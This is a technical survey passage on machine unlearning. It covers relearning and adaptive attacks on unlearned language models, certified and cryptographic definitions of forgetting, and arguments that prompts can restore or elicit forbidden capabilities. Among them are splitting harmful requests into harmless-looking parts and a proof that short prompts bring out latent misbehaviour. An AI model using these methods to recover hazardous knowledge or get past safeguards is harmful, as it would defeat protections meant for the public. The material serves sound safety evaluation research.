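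High accuracy on a multiple-choice test also doesn't show that a model can give useful help with a weapon. After some recoveries, the model could pick the right option but gave incorrect and overconfident answers in conversation. The criterion is "significant accuracy", with no numerical threshold. RMU fails by any reasonable threshold, but a method that let accuracy rise from 26% to 35% would be much harder to judge.

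Not every request needs the same strictness. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* treats silence as an adequate defence against someone trying to extract a copyrighted text word for word, but asks for equivalence to a retrained model for hazardous knowledge. None of the types of method it covers met that standard. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also call for adversarial testing, but they doubt that unlearning alone can control dangerous capabilities, because a model might work out a removed synthesis route from the ordinary chemistry it is supposed to keep. They see more promise in using unlearning for privacy requests.

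### Training against the attacker

Since adversarial training was one of the few image defences to survive, researchers have tried to build an equivalent for unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, make the comparison explicit. Their inner maximum is over small changes to the model's parameters, where Mądry and colleagues' was over small changes to a picture:

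$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it does well on the retain set. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The inner maximization searches for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\rho$, that would restore the most forgotten material. The outer minimization searches for parameters where even that change has little effect.

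Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so Fan and colleagues assume that the forget loss is approximately linear over such a short distance. The worst change then points straight along the gradient, and the first part of the objective becomes

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|$$

The second term penalizes steepness, because a small step in the right direction can undo much of the forgetting on a steep slope but not on flat ground. Models trained this way resisted relearning better on WMDP and MUSE, and they also resisted adversarial prompts better.

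The approximation considers only a single step, whereas Mądry and colleagues had used many steps for images, partly because one-step training had known weaknesses. The limit $\rho$ also has a different meaning here. A small change to a picture leaves it looking the same, so its correct label still applies, but nothing keeps an attacker within a distance $\rho$ of the unlearned model, and training for longer can move the model further away. Fan and colleagues' method can make relearning slower or less effective without making it impossible.

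*AGT^AO* (2026) applies the inner maximum to the model's internal states instead. It leaves the simulated attacker out of the first phase of training because unlearning is already unstable then. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) trains against bounded changes to both internal states and parameters.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why relearning works so well. Existing methods mostly alter the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses changes there. Changes along minor directions are harder to reverse, and when a method made changes there, relearning restored less of the hazardous knowledge measured by WMDP.

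All these results need testing by people who want to break the methods. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues described their method as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. Łucki and colleagues noted in the same year that the method could prevent some attacks based on further training but had no effect on others. Rando and colleagues cite later work that broke many recent defences of this general kind.

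### Where the analogy stops

The case for adaptive testing carries over from images to unlearning almost unchanged, but the rule limiting attacks to small changes does not. Although Gilmer and colleagues had good reasons to call that rule unrealistic, it gave adversarial-example research a common measure. Mądry and colleagues' 46% in 2017 and the 75.28% in *VanillaBench* both refer to tiny changes to CIFAR-10 images, so the difference between them is a reasonable indication of progress.

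Adversarial-example research can limit changes to a picture by what people can see, but unlearning has no natural limit that separates fair attacks from unfair ones. An attacker might reword a question, sample a thousand answers, read the model's internal states or train it further. JensUn's 0% and the 64.7% that Łucki and colleagues recovered from RMU's model come from different data and very different attackers, so comparing them doesn't show which method forgets more. A researcher could choose a limit, such as a fixed number of training steps, but that choice would depend on a judgement about likely attackers, not on the meaning of "forgotten".

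Attackers on unlearned models may also change the parameters. In research on image classifiers, white-box attackers may only inspect them, because someone who could retrain a classifier could trivially make it inaccurate. An unlearned model's parameters may still contain the information the attacker wants, and the attacker can extract it even if doing so breaks the rest of the model. Rando and colleagues therefore describe this attacker as strictly more powerful than the one in image research.

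A classifier is robust if it labels every permitted version of every picture correctly, whatever its parameters contain. Unlearning often comes with a claim that knowledge is absent from the model, and good behaviour cannot establish that. Łucki and colleagues excluded one method, although it outperformed RMU, because it filters prompts before they reach the model and leaves the knowledge in place. Such a filter might be a good defence if a company only offers access through a website, but it would be useless if the company publishes the model.

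The claim that knowledge is absent also changes what a successful attack proves. If a tiny change to a picture produces a wrong label, the classifier has made a mistake, however the attacker found the change. But a correct answer from an unlearned model could be a guess or come from the attack itself. Athalye and colleagues' advice to take the worst attack for each picture would therefore greatly overstate how much knowledge remains if applied to WMDP's four-choice questions. If five attacks each produced an independent random guess, at least one would be right on 76% of the questions. Here too, the evaluator would need a retrained model as a control.

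Some researchers think language models should be easier to secure than classifiers, because a safe language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier has to give the right label. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways and can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Unlearning has the further difficulty that the model must keep neighbouring knowledge, so it cannot become safe by refusing to discuss biology.

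### Could anyone certify forgetting?

Some image defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given picture can alter the classifier's label. Schwinn and colleagues describe attacks as giving a lower bound on a model's vulnerability and certificates as giving an upper bound. When the two bounds are close, an evaluator has a close estimate of the worst case without having tried every attack.

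In practice the gap between them is large, even for images. Most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or require much more computation, and both problems are worse for language models.

Scholten and colleagues' bound on leaks is a partial counterpart for unlearning, but it covers only one prompt and one set of sampling settings. An image certificate covers every change in the permitted set, including untried ones. To match it, a developer would have to define a set of prompts or parameter changes and prove that leakage stays low for all of them. Fan and colleagues' method trains the model towards low leakage under changes smaller than $\rho$, but it relies on a linear approximation, which doesn't prove that leakage stays low. Even a proof would not cover attackers who make changes larger than $\rho$.

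A developer who retrains a model without a particular example knows that the example had no influence on the result, and doesn't need an attack to confirm it. Image classifiers have no comparable route to guaranteed robustness, because leaving a few pictures out of the training data isn't enough to make them robust. Formal guarantees of unlearning are also based on comparison with a retrained model. Rando and colleagues note that exact unlearning methods exist for traditional classifiers, whose training examples are separate and often free of duplicates. But retraining guarantees only the removal of the examples on the developer's list, which is not enough when the request is to remove a whole subject.

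## Computational unlearning: forgetting defined as a cryptographic game

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one requires a rule for how alike they have to be. Under TOFU's rule, a statistical test on prepared questions must find no difference between them. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter rule called computational unlearning, which requires that no efficient procedure can tell the two models apart. The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers define security through a guessing game.

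### The game behind encryption

A game between two players, a challenger and an adversary, can test whether an encryption scheme keeps messages secret. The challenger holds the secret key. The adversary sends the challenger two messages of equal length. The challenger chooses one by tossing a coin, whose outcome is the hidden bit $b$, then encrypts that message and returns the result. The adversary then makes a guess, $b'$, about which message was encrypted.

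Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure how far the adversary does better than that. This is the adversary's advantage:

$$\text{Adv}=P(b'=b)-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

An advantage of 0 means that the encrypted text was no help, and an advantage of ½ means that the adversary always wins.

The test is strict because the adversary writes the messages. An adversary who could read even one letter of an encrypted text could win by writing two messages that differ in that letter. A scheme that passes the test therefore hides every part of every message, and its designers don't need to list what an adversary might want to know.

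An adversary can always try a few keys at random, so its advantage against a practical scheme is never exactly 0. Cryptographers therefore require only that the advantage be negligible. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) give the usual definition in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, using a security parameter $\lambda$ such as the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if, for every positive polynomial $p$, it is smaller than $1/p(\lambda)$ once $\lambda$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible (about $3\times10^{-39}$ for a 128-bit key), but $1/\lambda^2$ is not. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of its input. This rules out trying every key, but it doesn't set a limit in hours or money.

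### The same game with two models

Brimhall and colleagues replace the two messages with two models. Their game has seven steps:

1. The challenger describes the training algorithm and the unlearning algorithm.
2. The adversary chooses a training dataset.
3. The challenger trains the original model on this dataset and gives the model to the adversary.
4. The adversary chooses a forget set from the dataset.
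5. The challenger unlearns the forget set from the original model, and separately trains a retrained model on the remaining data.
6. The challenger tosses a coin to decide the order of these two models and presents them in that order.
7. The adversary guesses which one is the unlearned model.

A method achieves computational unlearning if every efficient adversary has at most a negligible advantage. In the white-box version, the adversary receives the parameters of both models. In the black-box version, it can only send them inputs and see their outputs. The adversary still has the full original model, because step 3 is the same in both versions.

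Retraining passes this test perfectly because the two models then come from the same random process. K-nearest neighbours, a simple classifier, stores its training examples and labels a new case by looking at the most similar ones. Deleting an example from storage leaves exactly the classifier that would have existed without it, so deletion also passes the test and takes much less computation than retraining. This method can't be used on a neural network, which has no such store of examples.

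To count as a solution, unlearning must also cost less than retraining. (The inequality in the paper runs the other way, which must be a slip.)

Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may know much less than this adversary. They chose a strong adversary so that a method that passes is also safe against weaker ones, and they let the adversary choose the forget set because users choose what to delete. The game therefore takes the worst case over datasets, forget sets and efficient tests, and averages only over the randomness in training and unlearning.

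One weakness in the analogy with encryption is that a particular network has nothing that clearly corresponds to a key length. An encryption designer can lengthen the key until the advantage is as small as needed. Brimhall and colleagues pass $\lambda$ to the procedure that sets a model's starting parameters, but they describe this as a formality. "Negligible" therefore has no definite meaning for a single trained model, and an evaluator can only measure the advantage and decide whether it is small enough.

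The game also assumes that the challenger honestly carries out the deletion. In a different game by Eisenhofer and colleagues, the dishonest party is the company running the model, which may want to avoid the expense of unlearning. The company must supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed procedure and that the user's record is no longer in the training data. Inspecting the model isn't enough, because different datasets can lead to the same parameters. A company that skipped the deletion would be caught, but the proof doesn't show that the agreed procedure makes a model forget.

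### Why deterministic unlearning fails

An algorithm is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Training a neural network is usually random, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary between runs, but some unlearning methods are deterministic. For example, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) finds the parts of a network that carry the most information about the forget set and scales down their weights.

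The adversary can beat any deterministic method without studying the models at all. It has the original model, the forget set and the unlearning algorithm, so it can run the algorithm and get an exact copy of the unlearned model. Then it picks the candidate that matches the copy. This fails only if retraining happens to produce the same model, because both candidates then match and the adversary has to guess. If that happens with probability $p$, the adversary wins with probability

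$$P(b'=b)=(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=1-\tfrac{p}{2}$$

and its advantage is

$$\text{Adv}=\frac{1-p}{2}$$

For a network with millions of parameters, $p$ is practically zero, so the advantage is practically ½, the maximum. A negligible advantage would require $p$ to be almost 1, which means retraining would have to produce practically the same model every time. (The published proof omits the adversary's guess when both candidates match, but its conclusion still holds.) In the black-box version, the adversary compares answers instead of parameters, so it also needs an input on which the candidates give different answers.

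Similarly, when training is deterministic, the adversary can repeat the retraining, so an unlearning method can pass only by producing exactly the retrained model.

Adding some randomness to the method isn't enough to pass. If a developer changes every parameter by a tiny random amount, neither candidate will match the adversary's copy exactly, but the adversary can pick the closer one. To hide the difference, unlearned models would have to vary as much as retrained models and in the same way.

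### Privacy noise and useless models

Differential privacy can supply the necessary randomness. A procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small additive term $\delta$. Brimhall and colleagues apply differential privacy to a model that adds random noise to its answers. Their unlearning step leaves the model unchanged and only draws new noise.

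They prove that this passes the black-box game only if $\delta$ is negligible and

$$\varepsilon\le\ln(1+\text{negl}(\lambda))$$

which makes $\varepsilon$ negligible too. The requirement is so strict because the adversary can send many queries and add up small differences. Practical systems usually limit the number of queries, but the game doesn't.

A model with enough noise to pass this test is useless. The unlearned model is the original with new noise, so the two give similar answers. To pass, both must also answer like a model retrained without the forget set, whichever forget set the adversary chooses. The adversary can choose the whole dataset, which leaves nothing to retrain on, so the original must perform about as well as an untrained model.

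The argument is sound but much narrower than the abstract's warning of "extreme utility collapse" for approaches based on differential privacy. Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only noise added to answers, and that the result does not necessarily extend to private training, which adds noise to the parameters while the model learns. The argument also depends on an unlearning step that ignores the request. A method that changed the model more when it had more to forget could stay useful after small deletions and return an untrained model only when asked to forget everything, as nearest-neighbour classifiers already do.

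### What the experiments found

Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier they had trained on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. They tried two ways of telling the models apart. One uses a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's responses whether an example was in its training data. The other uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, to compare each candidate's predictions on the forget set with those of the original model.

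In 128 trials, each with a new random forget set, the adversary guessed correctly more than 60% of the time at every forget-set size. Its success rate rose as the forget set grew. When the forget set was a whole class, such as all 5,000 pictures of one kind of object, the adversary was right 100% of the time.

A success rate of 60% is an advantage of 0.1. With 128 trials, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, so the smallest advantages are uncertain, though all the results were statistically distinguishable from chance. The measured advantages are also lower bounds, because the forget sets were mostly random and the tests used only the models' outputs, whereas an adversary in the full game could choose a more revealing forget set and inspect the parameters.

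Many of the methods were detectable because they overcorrected. Their developers had tried to make membership attacks fail, and the unlearned models often scored lower on these attacks than models that had never seen the data. The divergence test showed the opposite fault, since unlearned models usually stayed much closer to the original model than retrained models did.

Certified deep unlearning, one of the four methods, has a mathematical guarantee and adds noise of size $\sigma$. With a random forget set of 1,000 pictures, the divergence test identified its models every time, at all five values of $\sigma$ from 0.00001 to 0.1. More noise moved the unlearned model further from the original. At some $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.01, it would be about as far from the original as a retrained model is, and this test would stop working. Brimhall and colleagues left that range for later work,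 and a different test might still succeed there.

They tested image classifiers rather than language models to keep the experiments quick, but they expect the definition to extend naturally to language models. They point out that specifying the forget set would be difficult, because removing every text that contains the word "weapon" would not remove everything a model knows about weapons. They also suggest treating the fine-tuning of an existing model as the training stage of the game. TOFU would suit this version well because its retrained models already come from fine-tuning alone.

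### Certified removal and the original model

The guarantee behind certified deep unlearning is called certified removal. Let $U$ be the model that training and then unlearning produces, and $R$ the model that retraining produces. Both are random. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set of models $T$,

$$P(U\in T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(R\in T)+\delta$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes $e^\varepsilon$ as a bound on the probability of distinguishing the two, but this can't be right, because $e^\varepsilon$ is greater than 1. It bounds a ratio. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0, anything that happens 10% of the time with retrained models happens at most about 11% of the time with unlearned ones.

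The bound can be turned into a success rate. Suppose an observer sees a single model, which is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and has to say which it is. With $\delta=0$, the observer is right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}$$

This limit is 52.5% for $\varepsilon=0.1$, 73% for $\varepsilon=1$ and 99.3% for $\varepsilon=5$. It applies to every test, including those not yet invented, so a small $\varepsilon$ gives a strong worst-case guarantee.

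*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes how certified unlearning methods usually work. They estimate the retrained model with an update that takes little compute, calculate how far off the estimate could be, and add enough noise to hide the error. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) lists methods that add the noise to the training objective, to the final parameters or at every training step. *Hard to Forget* (2021) reviews a method for linear models that adds it during the original training.

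These differences affect which methods the argument about deterministic unlearning covers. Brimhall and colleagues class both the linear method and certified deep unlearning as deterministic, which fits the first but seems wrong for the second. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* presents unlearning as a randomised process, and Brimhall and colleagues varied the size of its noise themselves. The theorem therefore does not show that the adversary can recognise models produced by certified deep unlearning, although their experiment does.

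A certificate doesn't guarantee success in the game because the adversary there also has the original model. For example, if differentially private training adds enough noise, the result hardly depends on any one record, so the original model already satisfies certified removal for that record without any unlearning. But leaving the model unchanged loses the game, because the adversary can compare the candidates with the original model and pick the identical one.

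The certificate compares the overall distributions of unlearned and retrained models. It does not account for the link between a particular unlearned model and its original, which the adversary can exploit. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a related gap, in which adversarial examples made for particular models can be easier to tell apart than the guarantee for the models suggests.

Certified methods do much better against an auditor who lacks the original trained model. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) gave such an auditor the starting parameters and the order of the training data. In each run, they trained on a random half of a pool of data batches, unlearned that half, and had the auditor guess from the final model which batches had been used in training. After perfect unlearning, the final model contains no trace of the choice, so the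 auditor can do no better than chance. The number of correct guesses therefore gives a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$.

In tests on small images and Shakespeare's text, the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ were very small for the certified methods but often exceeded 50 or 60 for methods without guarantees. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, which is practically no protection. The small bounds are consistent with the certified methods' claimed guarantees but don't prove that the methods are sound, because a better auditor might raise the bounds.

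Certificates remain hard to obtain for language models. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, most certified methods assume that the training problem is convex (roughly, that it has a single valley) or has a unique best solution. Neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions, and only a few recent methods avoid them.

### Random records and chosen ones

A security game can also be average-case. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, randomly divide a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a held-out test set the same size as the forget set. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The adversary gets the unlearned model and some records from either the forget set or the test set, and has to say which.

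They calculate the advantage over all possible divisions of the data. Let $r_F$ be how often the adversary answers "test set" when the records come from the forget set, and $r_T$ how often it gives this answer when they come from the test set, both averaged over divisions. Then

$$\text{Adv}=|r_F-r_T|$$

This advantage ranges from 0 to 1, twice the range in Brimhall and colleagues' game. Unlearning quality is 1 minus the highest advantage that any efficient adversary achieves.

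Retraining scores perfectly because each division of the data is matched by another that swaps the forget and test sets and keeps the retain set. The retrained model depends only on the retain set, so it is the same under both divisions. Suppose an adversary always guesses that a blurred picture of a cat came from the test set. If the picture is in the forget set under one division, it is in the test set under the other, so the adversary is wrong once and right once, and its bias cancels out. Ordinary membership tests use a single division without this cancellation, so retraining can score worse on them than an approximate method.

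Nobody can run every division, but two are enough if they are mirror images of each other. Tu and colleagues show that two arbitrary divisions would not be enough, because an adversary designed around a known pair could reach an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

On CIFAR-10, without differential privacy, SSD scored 0.888 for quality and retraining scored 0.993. A model with no unlearning scored 0.587, although an ideal adversary might have brought that much lower. Tu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the weakness of current membership attacks, which judge each record separately, so the scores are upper limits on quality.

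They also prove that certified removal limits the advantage:

$$\text{Adv}\le 2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^\varepsilon+1}\right)$$

With $\delta=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 0.1. It reaches 1 when $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1, and for larger $\varepsilon$ it rules out nothing. Their experiments used $\varepsilon$ values of 50, 150 and 600, so they confirm that quality tends to fall as $\varepsilon$ rises but don't test the bound.

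This game is worst-case over adversaries and average-case over data. Tu and colleagues chose random divisions because evaluators rarely know which records people will ask to delete, and because their proofs fail for other choices. They acknowledge that non-random requests, such as deleting a whole class, are much harder. SSD did best of the approximate methods they tested, but in Brimhall and colleagues' game the adversary could always identify models unlearned with SSD when the request covered a whole class.

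*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) focuses its game on the most exposed records. The researchers ran a standard membership attack on ordinary trained models to find 600 pictures that the models had strongly memorised and 600 that the attack could hardly detect. They then unlearned both groups together. The table shows the share of forgotten records that their attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of records that had never been in the training data. Random guessing would identify 1%.

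| Method | Random records | Exposed records, mixed set | Protected records, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse unlearning | 1% | 1.9% | 1.06% |
| Scrub | 3% | 8.53% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent with fine-tuning | 7% | 22.75% | 0.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 18.48% | 1.59% |

Sparse unlearning removes a network's smallest weights and then trains it on the retain set. Scrub pushes the model away from its old predictions on the forget set, and NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. But for two of the methods, the attack found about a fifth of the exposed records and almost none of the protected records. Averaging over both groups would greatly understate the risk to the people behind the exposed records.

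The same researchers tested two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT2-small, on seven-token sequences that the models had memorised. In the worst case, their attack identified 54% of the forgotten sequences at the same 1% false positive rate. They acknowledge that training many copies of a large language model for this kind of test would be impractical.

The most exposed records differ from the hardest forget sets that Fan and colleagues searched for, which held pictures that a model could still classify correctly after unlearning. When they deleted 10% of CIFAR-10, a retrained model misclassified 5.28% of the deleted pictures if they were chosen at random, but none if they were the hardest set.

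Matching a retrained model can be easy on these sets. One method, CF-k, only continues training the network's last few layers on the retain set. Across four measures of accuracy and membership, it differed from retraining by an average of 4.36 percentage points on random forget sets and 0.08 points on the hardest ones. CF-k came so close on the hardest sets because it changes the model very little, and the retrained model could also still classify the pictures in those sets.

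Methods that relabel the forgotten pictures did far worse. For one of them, SalUn, the average difference rose from 1.89 to 24.51 points. Anyone making a worst-case claim about data therefore needs to say whether "worst" means the records that are most exposed, most accurately predicted or furthest from retraining, since an evaluator would choose different records for each.

### Telling two models apart is not recovering a fact

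The main objection to computational unlearning is that the adversary can win the game without recovering any data. It chose the training data and the forget set, so it already knows what they contain. When it reruns a deterministic method and compares the results, it learns only which model is which.

If a developer retrains a model from scratch without the forget set and then writes a version number into the last decimal place of one parameter, the white-box adversary wins every round even though the model contains nothing about the deleted data. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives a related example against certified definitions, a mechanism that always returns the same untrained model. This mechanism is useless, but it reveals nothing about any record, and it can still fail the definition because its output doesn't resemble a retrained model.

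*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* tests separately whether an attack can tell if a record was ever in the training data and whether it can tell if a response comes from an unlearned or a retrained model. For sparse unlearning on exposed records, the attack was right 54.4% of the time about the record's history and 81.1% of the time about the type of model. Most of what made the unlearned model recognisable was therefore not evidence about the record, or at least not evidence this attack could use.

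The implication does hold in the other direction, and this is the best reason to take the game seriously. Suppose an efficient attack $a$ recovers a forgotten fact from the unlearned model with probability $s(M_u,a)$ and from the retrained model with probability $s(M_r,a)$, averaged over training runs. An adversary can run the attack on the first of the two candidates. If the fact comes out, it guesses that this is the unlearned model, and otherwise it guesses the other one. It wins with probability

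$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s(M_u,a)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1-s(M_r,a)\big)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(s(M_u,a)-s(M_r,a)\big)$$

Excess leakage is at most twice the highest advantage of any efficient adversary. A method that passed the game would therefore have practically no excess leakage under any efficient attack, including adaptive attacks that nobody has designed yet, but a method that fails may have a lot of excess leakage or none.

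Encryption has the same one-way relationship. Cryptographers accept it because good schemes pass with little extra computation, so they lose little by rejecting a scheme whose flaw might have been harmless. For neural networks, Brimhall and colleagues leave finding a useful, general method that passes to future work. Until one exists, a company that insisted on passing would have to retrain, so rejecting methods for harmless differences would be expensive. The game works well for proving that forgetting has succeeded, but not for showing that it has failed.

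A method that passes can also remain open to some attacks, because the definition accepts anything a retrained model reveals. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) reports that an attacker who can query a model before and after a deletion can often work out which record was deleted, even if the second model was retrained from scratch. The risk was highest for small deletions and much lower when at least 5% of the data was deleted at once. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines a game in which such an attacker has to say which of three groups a record belongs to. Retraining would get a perfect score in Brimhall and colleagues' game in this situation.

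*Forget Unlearning* proves that, under repeated deletions, a certified method can reveal a little about a deleted record in each new release without breaking its certificate, and eventually reveal everything to someone who sees enough releases. A guarantee for the whole sequence of releases avoids this, but *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that it can require more noise than a guarantee for a single release, and noise lowers accuracy.

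Brimhall and colleagues propose several ways to relax their definition, which partly answer the main objection. One is to allow a fixed advantage instead of a negligible one. By the argument above, limiting every efficient adversary's advantage to 0.05 would keep excess leakage below 10%, which may be enough for a low-risk request. A fixed limit could also be applied to a single network, which has no security parameter. But the version number in the last decimal place would still count as a failure, because it gives the adversary the full advantage of ½.

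Another proposal is to withhold the original model from the adversary, who then can't rerun the unlearning method on it or measure how close each candidate is to it. Brimhall and colleagues accept that certified removal with tight enough bounds may then be sufficient. The change is reasonable for a company that has always kept its parameters private. If the company has already published the original, the change ignores access that attackers have, although they could then attack the original directly.

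They also consider letting the challenger delete more than the adversary requested. This could help methods that split the training data into parts and retrain a whole part at a time, but they are unsure whether it would define a meaningful form of unlearning. They reject a fixed limit on queries, which is common in differential privacy, because the company would have to retrain the model once users reached the limit.

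## Ununlearning: the argument that no model can meet a worst-case standard

Under computational unlearning, a model may reveal anything that a model retrained without the forget set would reveal. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this is too lenient for dangerous knowledge, because even the retrained model can be made to do what its developer wanted to prevent. They use the term ununlearning for the process in which someone puts the missing knowledge into the prompt and the model uses it.

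Their paper is a short conceptual argument without experiments. It covers what they call content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, such as help design a bioweapon, and it explicitly leaves out privacy.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. The developer wants the model to be unable to perform a certain act, whatever the user types.
2. At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the relevant data.
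3. A capable language model can carry out tasks that it knows only from a description or examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.
4. The model has to keep the simpler knowledge that the forbidden knowledge is built from, because permitted tasks need it too.
5. A user can therefore describe the forbidden concept in the prompt, and the model can combine the description with what it kept and perform the act.

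It follows that even perfect unlearning does not achieve the developer's aim. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the forbidden material, Shumailov and colleagues write the result as

$$\hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X)\approx M(\hat X)$$

Their example has six basic features, which they call axioms: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in a few words and then ask about tigers. Also removing "striped" would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. They make the same point about bombs. A user could describe a bomb by its properties to a model that knows chemistry but has never seen the word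 "bomb".

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They don't expect filters to be enough either, since an attacker can split a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

The argument is valid, but its importance depends on how much the user has to supply. Someone who pastes a complete recipe into the prompt gains little when the model repeats it, while someone who gets a working procedure from a one-sentence prompt gains a lot. Shumailov and colleagues do not measure where real cases fall between these two, and they acknowledge that models cannot perfectly solve some tasks from a description alone.

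Premise 2 is also less secure than it looks, because a damaged model can be worse at using the prompt than a model that never saw the data. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, asked TOFU questions with the correct answer included in the prompt. On a small Gemma model, six unlearning methods reduced performance on this task by between 15.5% and 100%. RMU's model answered one question with the syllable "den" over and over, although the answer was in front of it. A retrained model would presumably have copied the answer out. By the developer's standard in premise 1, RMU did better than perfect unlearning on these questions, at the price of a model that breaks down when a forgotten subject comes up. (A user might still get around this by changing the names, as in the bomb example.)

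Peng and colleagues want an unlearned model to still be able to use deleted facts when the prompt supplies them. For example, people may paste their own records or a book chapter into a chatbot and want help with it, even though the company has deleted the same text from the model. Peng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the facts. On Gemma, the average score on these questions rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, while results without the facts in the prompt changed by only about two percentage points. "Ununlearning" presents this same ability as a failure of unlearning. Both positions can be right, because Peng and colleagues are writing about personal records and copyrighted text, while "Ununlearning" is about weapons.

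### Facts that follow from other facts

A user may not need to supply anything if the forgotten fact follows from facts the model kept. The developer then has to remove some of those facts too, or weaken the model's reasoning, and either change makes the model less useful.

How often this happens depends on the subject. Much of biology and computer security follows from other knowledge, whereas a person's phone number doesn't. WMDP's developers supplied a forget set of technical texts, assuming that a model without them would be reduced to guessing on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. *SHRED* (2026) tests this assumption by searching the texts for any word of at least seven characters from each correct answer. The search found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences.

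Word matching is crude, and it can also miss real overlap, for example when the correct answer is a number or a short word. Still, it is good evidence that a model could learn or work out many of the answers from other sources. A model retrained without the forget set would probably score well above 25%, so an unlearned model with a similar score has not necessarily kept anything it was supposed to forget.

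### Prompts for any behaviour the model can show

The third argument comes from alignment research. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any tendency towards a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$, with a small weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

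$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

A prompt changes the weights. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model is continuing as the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If $s$ consists of sentences typical of the bad component, each one multiplies these odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components differ enough for the logarithm of the odds to rise by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average. To bring the model's expected behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad component's, a prompt then needs only about

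$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\Big)$$

sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9/\beta$ sentences. For behaviours such as disagreeableness in Llama models, they estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ at between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. In an experiment on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the estimate was about three sentences, roughly the number it actually took. (They had no way to extract the model's real components, so they used a copy fine-tuned to misbehave as a stand-in for the bad one.)

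The theorem requires a component of the model that keeps misbehaving from one sentence to the next, whatever the prompt. It doesn't show that any output with non-zero probability can be elicited, though people sometimes summarise it that way. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and state a certain phone number once in every billion sentences. That output has a non-zero probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no such component.

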